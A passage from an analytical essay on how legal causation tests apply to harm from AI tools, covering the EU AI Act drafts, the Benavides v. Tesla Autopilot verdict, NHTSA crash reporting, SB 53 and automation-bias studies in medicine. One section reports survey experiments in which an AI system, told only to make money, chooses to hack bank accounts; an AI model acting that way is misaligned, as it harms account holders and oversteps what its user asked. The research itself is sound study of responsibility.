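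The American test therefore covers information and, more vaguely, time, but not measured performance. The statute, as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), concerns software "intended for the purpose of enabling" an independent review. A maker can meet that standard without showing how often clinicians catch the software's errors, and a doctor who could review a recommendation may not do so at the end of a long shift.

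The European Commission's draft text on safety components contains no general rule on human checks. The outcome in its gas example depends on how the product is designed, which suggests that a built-in valve can earn credit, but no example gives credit for a driver or a radiologist. Under the draft, supervising or controlling another system that performs a safety function is itself a safety function, so an AI system that monitors an AI emergency brake is also a safety component. This is sensible, because otherwise a maker could rely on an unregulated check.

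Crediting a human check would be circular under the AI Act. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If the radiologist's reading took a scanner's software out of the high-risk category, the maker would no longer have that duty, even though the lower classification depended on the oversight. The final guidelines could avoid this by crediting a human check only at its measured success rate when the component is wrong, and not at all if that rate is unmeasured. In the invented figures, the rate is only 60%, so the software would remain a safety component.

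## When a human decision stands between malfunction and harm

When a tool misses a tumour and a qualified radiologist orders no tests, the miss can still be a factual cause of the harm. If a flag would have led the radiologist to order tests, the maker cannot defeat factual cause under the but-for test by arguing that the tool only displayed a result and the radiologist made the decision.

The NESS test includes the all-clear only if we treat the radiologist's decision as an outcome with its own causes, such as the all-clear, the faintness of the tumour and the radiologist's trust in the tool. Otherwise the all-clear may look superfluous, because the decision and the growing tumour are already sufficient for the harm. Someone who thinks that free choices follow no causal laws will deny that any set of such causes guarantees the decision. Hart and Honoré took roughly this view, and described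 a different relation, in which one person gives another a reason and the other acts on it.

In practice, an investigator using either approach has to find out whether the radiologist relied on the all-clear. If the radiologist never looks at the tool's results, a flag would have changed nothing, as with the nurse who would have ignored the alarm.

### When a choice ends responsibility

The maker's defence is stronger as an argument about legal responsibility. In law, an *intervening act* is something a person does between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Some intervening acts end the defendant's responsibility, usually under the doctrine of proximate cause, even though the defendant's conduct is still a factual cause of the harm.

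For Hart and Honoré, the clearest case of a later act breaking the causal chain is a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intends the result. Britain's House of Lords applied a similar principle in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The man would not have died from that injection without Kennedy's help, but the court held that Kennedy had not caused the death for the purposes of manslaughter, because the man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug.

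A radiologist who believes a tool's false all-clear and orders no tests makes a free choice but not an informed one, because the radiologist has accepted the tool's error. A driver with two seconds to react to a steering fault may be fully informed but has hardly any choice. The defence that the human decision, rather than the malfunction, caused the harm works better if the radiologist sees the shadow on the scan, recognises a probable tumour and does nothing because the shift is ending.

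Foreseeability also matters. Careless mistakes are common, so courts often hold that a manufacturer should have expected them. A bizarre or malicious act is more likely to end the manufacturer's responsibility, but even a crime doesn't always do so. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, yet the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, because the purpose of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

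The same reasoning applies naturally to AI systems that exist to guide a decision, although *Stansbie* is about a door and extending it to software is analysis rather than settled law. A hospital buys a tumour-detection tool to help radiologists decide whether to order tests. When a wrong result influences that decision, the maker can hardly describe the decision as an outside event. The radiologist's role in catching the tool's mistakes is a good reason to hold the radiologist responsible as well, but it does little to excuse the maker, since each was supposed to protect the patient from the other's errors.

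### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit about a car crash raised nearly all of these issues. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to a jury.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

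The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee clearly behaved badly. He admitted that he could have clearly seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking, and that he knew he was responsible for stopping at signs. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out an inattentive driver. He had often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. But he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a parked car.

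Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it. It also denied any malfunction and said the emergency brake and collision warning were designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one.

The plaintiffs therefore relied on design defects. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could also use it on smaller roads. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts also said Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had records of McGee's misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

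The but-for test gives a clearer result for the car's failure to brake or warn than for the complaint that Autopilot was available on that road. Alan Moore, an expert witness, testified that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or at least slow down. McGee's distraction doesn't weaken this argument, since distracted drivers most need a warning. It is much harder to know what would have happened if Autopilot had been unavailable. Drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign, and another expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would still have used his phone.

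Judge Bloom let the design claim go to trial. Her order cites a Florida rule requiring that the injury would not have occurred but for the defect, but she decided causation by asking whether a defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent. The plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would otherwise have left his phone alone. She also rejected the argument that McGee was the sole cause, because an injury can have several proximate causes.

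The intervening-act doctrine helps explain why McGee's carelessness did not end the case. He chose to reach for the phone, but no one suggested that he meant to hit anyone. The plaintiffs argued that his inattention was a predictable result of the design, and that only something "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" would have relieved Tesla of liability. The 23 strikeouts on record would make it difficult to call his inattention extraordinary.

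The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury found that both a defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes. Marquette University Law School reports that it assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the company rather than compensate anyone. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate lawsuit.

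These percentages do not measure factual causation. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in the car, each was a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting the company. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot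 crash verdict*). The appeal seems to be still pending as of early December 2026, so the verdict is weak authority for now. Even if it survives, it will not bind other courts.

### Reporting a crash without deciding its cause

The verdict on the crash's causes came more than six years after the crash. A regulator that wants early warning can't wait that long, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) avoids this delay by leaving causation out of its reporting rule. Its standing order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain serious crashes if a driver-assistance or automated-driving system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash.

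The Key Largo crash happened before the order existed, but it shows why the time window is useful. Autopilot had shut itself off before the impact, so a rule limited to systems running at the moment of collision would not have covered it. Under the 30-second rule, a manufacturer would have to report such a crash even if it believed the driver was entirely at fault.

The reports include crashes in which the automation made no difference, such as when another car hits a stationary Tesla from behind. They also omit some relevant crashes, such as when a system hands control back to a confused driver who crashes 40 seconds later, outside the reporting window. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many crashes automation caused, but the reports give investigators a set of cases that the manufacturer has not filtered by its own view of the cause.

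A hospital could apply a similar rule to the tumour-detection tool and report every late cancer diagnosis in which the tool's result was available to the radiologist. In the invented figures, this would include all 20 harmed patients, and no one would have to decide what the radiologist would have seen without the tool.

### User errors in the EU's draft

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents requires a causal judgement. Its but-for test covers a case in which a faulty image analysis leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. The next paragraph, however, limits causation to incidents not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

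The two paragraphs are in tension because a wrong diagnosis is a user error. The tension is clearest in the Commission's example of a doctor who fails to detect a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". If the condition was easy to identify, a maker could argue that the exclusion covers the doctor's mistake.

The exclusion's scope depends on what "due to" means, and neither of two possible readings gives the paragraph a sensible purpose. If an incident is due to a user's error whenever it would not have happened without that error, the exclusion removes nearly every case of a misled doctor, including the Commission's own examples. If the user's error must be the sole cause, the exclusion removes almost nothing beyond what the but-for test already removes.

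A better reading relies on the word "unexpected". Following a wrong output is not an unexpected error. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so the legislature expected such errors. The Commission also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines partly by reference to foreseeable human behaviour, among the uses that can lead to a reportable incident. This reading covers a doctor misled by a false all-clear, but not one who opens the wrong patient's file and acts on that patient's correct result.

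Even this reading gives a provider some leeway, because the provider is the first to decide what it expected. A provider that has never studied how doctors respond to its tool's mistakes might sincerely call every such response unexpected. The final guidance could fix this by treating a response as expected whenever a competent provider should have expected it.

EU medical-device law handles user error more neatly because its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", or mistakes that a device's design encourages, as the European Commission mentions in a footnote. Since that law also governs most reports of injuries from AI medical devices, the AI Act's user-error exclusion will matter more for other systems, such as one that helps an operator decide which emergency calls are urgent.

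### The exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions

Regulators face the same problem when they classify systems in advance. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency calls and safety components of critical infrastructure. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

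The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's May 2026 draft on classification or follow closely from its explanations.

| Condition | A system that could qualify | A system that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts university applications by the level of study applied for | Ranks the applicants |
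| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Compares completed benefits decisions with earlier ones for quality control | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
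| It performs a preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends whether to grant the claim |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. This rule is broad. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the *recruiters*. A customs system that assesses the risk of consignments from data on goods, routes and payments does not profile anyone.

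The exemption applies only to systems on the Annex III list, so the maker of a safety component in a water network might be able to use it. AI that is high-risk as a product or as a safety component of one doesn't qualify, so the maker of a scanner's tumour-detection software can't use the exemption.

Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, and must register exempt systems in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and penalize providers who misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

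The Commission gives little weight to the presence of a human decision-maker. In the draft, it says that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, and that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. If a system is intended to recommend a decision in a particular case, the Commission treats the system's role as decisive, even though an official makes the final choice.

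### What "materially influence" means

The Commission's approach is broader than a but-for test. Suppose a system recommends refusing a benefits claim that the official would have refused anyway. The recommendation made no difference to this claimant, but a system intended to make such recommendations is still high-risk.

A contribution test fits better. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a system without material influence has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of decision-making. A recommendation affects the substance of a decision if it becomes one of the reasons for it, even if the other reasons would have been enough on their own, much as under the NESS test.

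Unlike a contribution test, however, the four conditions depend on what a system is intended to do rather than what it actually contributes. A system would still be high-risk if officials completely ignored its recommendations, because its purpose is to recommend.

The opposite error is more worrying. The European Commission suggests that a system that flags incomplete forms for staff to return to applicants could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. Suppose it wrongly flags a complete benefits application, an official sends it back, and the applicant misses the deadline. The malfunction is a but-for cause of the lost benefit, though the system never judged the merits of the claim. Unlike the failure route for safety components, which is based on the effects of a malfunction, the exemption is based mainly on the system's role when it works properly.

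"Materially influence" therefore classifies a system by the role its provider intended it to have in a decision, so it is neither a but-for test nor a true contribution test. This makes the exemption easier to apply, because nobody has to predict how thousands of officials will respond to an output. The test is less suitable for safety components of critical infrastructure, where a simple procedural failure can be as dangerous as a bad recommendation. For example, a system that sorts pressure alarms into fixed categories could send an urgent alarm to a folder nobody reads.

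The Commission's draft sensibly treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence an individual decision. A provider can't split a recruitment tool into a sorter, a summariser and a scorer to claim that the first two are exempt, unless they are genuinely separable and do not feed into the assessment. A court has no such rule for deciding which failures to group when three obstacle detectors fail.

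### "Materially contribute" in American statutes

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses a similar phrase, defining catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a developer's activities with such a model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous damage. The thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

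This wording is looser than a but-for test because a contribution can be material even if other causes would have been enough without it. It also doesn't require the model to have malfunctioned. For example, the statute covers a model that gives expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon, and the model might do that while working as designed.

That example also reverses the usual rule about intervening acts. Someone who builds and releases a weapon acts freely and deliberately, knowing the result. In tort law, such an act is the kind most likely to end an earlier party's responsibility. Under SB 53, the developer has to manage the risk of such an act. The difference makes sense because the statute mainly requires developers to plan for and report dangers, while a tort claim determines who pays for a particular injury.

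Another part of the same definition, by contrast, may not apply if a person was supervising. It covers a model's own conduct if that conduct amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime and there is no meaningful human oversight.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had an explicit rule for harm inflicted by another person. Such harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's action was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced that language with definitions close to California's, including the phrase "materially contribute".

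The original version made a link harder to establish but gave courts more guidance. "Materially" could mean more than trivial or something close to substantial. British judges have had the same trouble with "material contribution" since *Wardlaw*, the silica dust case. The vagueness will probably matter less often in these statutes because their harm thresholds are so high. As Gomez and colleagues point out, a cyber breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both thresholds.

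### How people divide causality between humans and AI

Judges and juries have to apply words like "substantial" and "material" partly by common sense. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people make such judgements when an AI system is involved. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In every scenario, a person and an AI system both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. They also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

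In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third swapped the roles of human and AI.

| What happened | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
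| Human tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

The second and last rows show the effect of the swap most clearly. Whoever chose the hacking got the higher rating, but a human who chose it got 93 and an AI got 80. A human who gave the instruction to make money got 51, and an AI that gave it got 27. When the instruction specified hacking, participants rated the human higher in both roles. Carro and Lagnado think this is probably because people see AI as less autonomous.

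When a human told the AI to hack, participants thought the losses depended about equally on the human and the AI, and the counterfactual ratings for the two did not differ significantly. But participants gave the human a causal rating 20 points higher than the AI's. Something besides but-for dependence, probably intention or control, therefore affected the causal ratings. Hart and Honoré had proposed much the same about free and deliberate acts.

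Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the human user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. Participants rated the developer highly, giving it 78 when it had ignored its own safety tests, even though it was far removed from the hacking. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different.

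These results can help predict how jurors may react to questions of proximate cause and shared responsibility, where the law leaves room for common sense. For instance, they suggest that a defendant's lawyer could make a human user look less important by describing an AI product as several separate parts. They may also help legislators see where a vague causal word will lead to inconsistent verdicts.

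Public ratings of causality can't establish factual causation. Whether a radiologist would have ordered more tests after a correct flag depends on that radiologist and that scan, so a survey of the public can't determine it. The ratings also don't show what the law ought to be. If people assign less causality to an AI than to a human for the same act, that could reflect a sound view about autonomy or a bias that courts should correct.

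The experiments also differ from a malfunction case because all of them used one story about deliberate wrongdoing, with the facts plainly stated. A tumour-detection tool has no intentions, and the parties usually dispute what happened. Carro and Lagnado caution that their results depend on context, and the earlier studies they review had mixed results. In some studies of autonomous vehicles, for example, people blamed the human less than the system, whereas the Benavides jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver. Those jurors had also heard evidence and legal instructions, and their percentages had to add up to 100, while Carro and Lagnado's participants often gave both the human and the AI high ratings.

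## Whether causal tests undercount systems that shape decisions

An AI tool that only gives advice does harm by changing what somebody decides, and it may change many decisions slightly. One objection to causal tests is that they undercount this harm. The objection combines three arguments that need different replies. The first is that a court misses influence spread over many cases when it considers each case separately. The second is that the human who acted last gets the blame. The third is that a tool can do harm while working exactly as intended, so there is no malfunction to test.

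### Influence spread over many patients

In an invented example, doctors miss 1,000 diagnoses per 100,000 patients when working alone and 1,400 when they use a flawed advice tool. If the tool never prevents a miss, it harms 400 patients. But when one patient sues, the court needs to know how likely the doctor would have been to get the diagnosis right without the tool. This likelihood, called the probability of necessity, is 400/1,400, or about 29%. A court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim and, for the same reason, any claim from the other 1,399 patients.

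The probability passes 50% only if the tool more than doubles the risk. The maker could therefore harm up to 1,000 extra people per 100,000 patients without losing a case.

Better records would help some patients, because 29% is an average. Suppose the software makes doctors enter a diagnosis before it displays any advice. In 300 of the 1,400 cases, according to the log, the doctor entered the right diagnosis and changed it after reading the advice. Those 300 patients have strong claims. The tool harmed only 100 of the remaining 1,100, so the probability that it harmed any one of them falls to 9%.

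The 29% is a minimum, because the tool may also prevent some misses. If it caused 900 misses and prevented 500, the total would still be 1,400, but the probability of necessity would be 64% and every claim would pass.

A regulator doesn't need to know which 400 patients the tool harmed. Comparing 100,000 similar patients with the tool and 100,000 without it would show the excess. Chance would be a poor explanation, since the difference would typically vary by only about 50 at random. A single hospital with 1,000 patients would expect 14 misses instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

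Something similar happened with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not notice this pattern. The study measured the model's accuracy but not how many patients did worse than they would have without it.

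Incident reports are a poor substitute for such comparisons. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from one model spread over many people or deployments. They also note that providers may be unable to detect diffuse effects, which then come to light only if the people affected complain. But a patient usually doesn't know that their doctor took advice from a model, so they are unlikely to complain about it when the advice is bad.

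Comparing populations does not identify which patients a court should compensate. A court could award all 1,400 patients 29% of their losses. If the losses were equal, the maker would pay the same total as it would for fully compensating the 400 people it harmed. But those 400 would get less than a third of what they lost, and the other 1,000 would be paid for misses the tool did not cause. The more-likely-than-not standard doesn't allow such awards, so courts or legislatures would have to change the law.

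The argument from spread influence therefore shows a problem with courts deciding compensation claims one at a time, but not with the but-for test itself. The population comparison is also a but-for test, applied to a group.

NESS can also overcount causes. Among the 1,000 patients whose diagnoses the doctors would have missed anyway, some had both misleading symptoms and a doctor who trusted the tool. If either alone was enough to produce the miss, the case is overdetermined and NESS counts the tool's advice as a cause.

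| Method | Misses attributed to the tool, out of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| But-for test on each patient, with a 50% threshold | 0 |
| Comparison of patients with and without the tool | 400 |
| NESS, if every doctor trusted the tool enough to follow it | 1,400 |

The last figure is too high if some doctors would have disregarded the advice. A doctor might miss a diagnosis because of the symptoms alone, without ever reading the tool's equally wrong advice. Applied properly, the NESS test does not count that advice as a cause, because it did not contribute to the decision. But the file shows wrong advice followed by a matching wrong diagnosis, so an investigator could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the doctor relied on the tool.

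### How often people follow wrong advice

A recent experiment measured how often a doctor and an AI assistant make the same wrong diagnosis by coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly decided whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions, which the assistant produced either way. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% if they did not.

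Most of the matching errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. By the usual formula, the minimum probability of necessity is (55.8 − 38.8) / 55.8, or about 30%, very close to the figure in the invented example. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero, though it could also be much higher.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors without it could not look anything up, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be in a clinic. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

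Earlier experiments on automation bias found larger effects. The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides little information about the probability of necessity, because nobody read the images without suggestions. In another experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the median share they found fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Misses thus rose from 29% to 61%, so roughly half of the misses with AI would not have happened without the AI's error. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of errors, and ten readers is a small group.

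Training does not reliably prevent the problem. The same review describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

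The problem also arises with human advice. In a further experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. A hospital's wrong guideline or a respected colleague's wrong opinion would raise the same difficulty for a causal test.

In other trials, people used imperfect advice well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements). The cardiologists identified most of these, and those who used the system made fewer errors overall. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI advice were more accurate than both unaided students and the AI alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes.

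Doctors' experience seems to affect how they respond to AI advice, though not always in the same way. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Doctors can also ignore advice they should have taken. In an older trial of 50 physicians, also described in the review, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

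These results vary too much to presume either that advice causes the decision that follows or that a professional's judgement cancels its influence. For a particular tool, someone has to measure how its users respond when it is wrong.

### Blame that settles on the last human

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can absorb the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it at the expense of the nearest human. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised human error, although the design of the systems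 had left the operators and pilots badly placed to respond.

Neither causal test requires this outcome, since both can count the tool's miss as a cause alongside the radiologist's. Elish's argument is about responsibility, and someone who accepts it has a reason to apply the causal tests more often, because they account for the tool's contribution. The danger is that an investigator will write "doctor's error" and close the file without applying either test, and so never find out what the doctor would have done with a correct result.

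Incident records make it easy to undercount systems that shape decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) finds that existing AI incident databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes, partly because they depend on public sources. For an advice tool, the missing information would include what the tool displayed and whether the user read it before deciding.

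The categories in these records also affect which causes are counted. The AI Risk Repository, a widely used classification from MIT, has a category for over-reliance and unsafe use. But its separate list of causes classifies risks by whether a human, an AI system or something else brought them about. When a doctor accepts an AI system's false all-clear, both the doctor and the system are causes, and anyone who has to classify the case under one of them leaves out the other.

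Some indirect evidence suggests that coders find this difficult. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to code thousands of AI incidents. The models agreed closely on the kind of risk, scoring 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less, at 0.73 to 0.80, on whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, from its interaction with people or from wider effects on society. That is still respectable agreement, and it doesn't show that records blame humans too often. A direct test would compare the coded cause with a full investigation of the same incidents.

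Companies' own disclosures are also uneven. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator. Companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. A causal test probably doesn't explain this difference, however, since companies file these documents to warn investors about financial risks.

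Aviation investigators use a better format. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification that records causes at four levels, which are the individual's unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the quality of supervision and the organisation. "The pilot misread the display" is one entry among several. A hospital could use the same format to record a radiologist's miss, the tool's false all-clear and a reading target that allowed 30 seconds per scan.

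Legal complaints about medical AI are only starting to appear. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI. Those referrals are weak evidence of a moral crumple zone, though consistent with one, because the Council has no power over software companies.

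Elish's crumple zone argument applies only to people who have the formal power to intervene but lack the time or information to use it. A cardiologist who has the patient's records and enough time can catch most of an AI system's fabrications, and it is fair to expect that. The *Benavides* jury also held both the driver and Tesla responsible. The argument still works as a warning about investigations and public blame, but it doesn't identify a fault in either causal test.

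### Harm from a tool that works

A tool could also harm patients by making doctors perform worse when they aren't using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

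The researchers compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648.

The tool cannot have malfunctioned in any of the 648 examinations, because it was off. The but-for test still works if it is applied to the tool's introduction instead, by asking whether the doctor would have found the adenoma had the centre never introduced the tool. But the problem of spread influence then returns. Suppose half of the patients had an adenoma (an invented figure). Doctors would have missed it in 21.6% of patients before the tool's introduction and 27.6% afterwards, so the probability of necessity for a missed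 adenoma would be only about 22%.

It is far from certain that the tool caused the drop. The study was observational, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

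Later work has not confirmed a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
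|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error around the before-to-after change excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths.

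The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. Even if it does, it could still harm a patient examined on a day when the system is down.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, is a closer comparison. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers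 of the AI system.

Some doctors dispute that a drop in unaided performance is necessarily harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the drop as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and attend more to others. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

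A randomised study found a short-term effect in a much simpler task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant that supplied correct answers to fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The researchers suspected that they had excluded more weak participants from the group without the assistant, so they repeated the experiment with a skill test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant.

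The assistant did exactly what its users wanted, but they still did worse afterwards. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and users lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that it harms patients.

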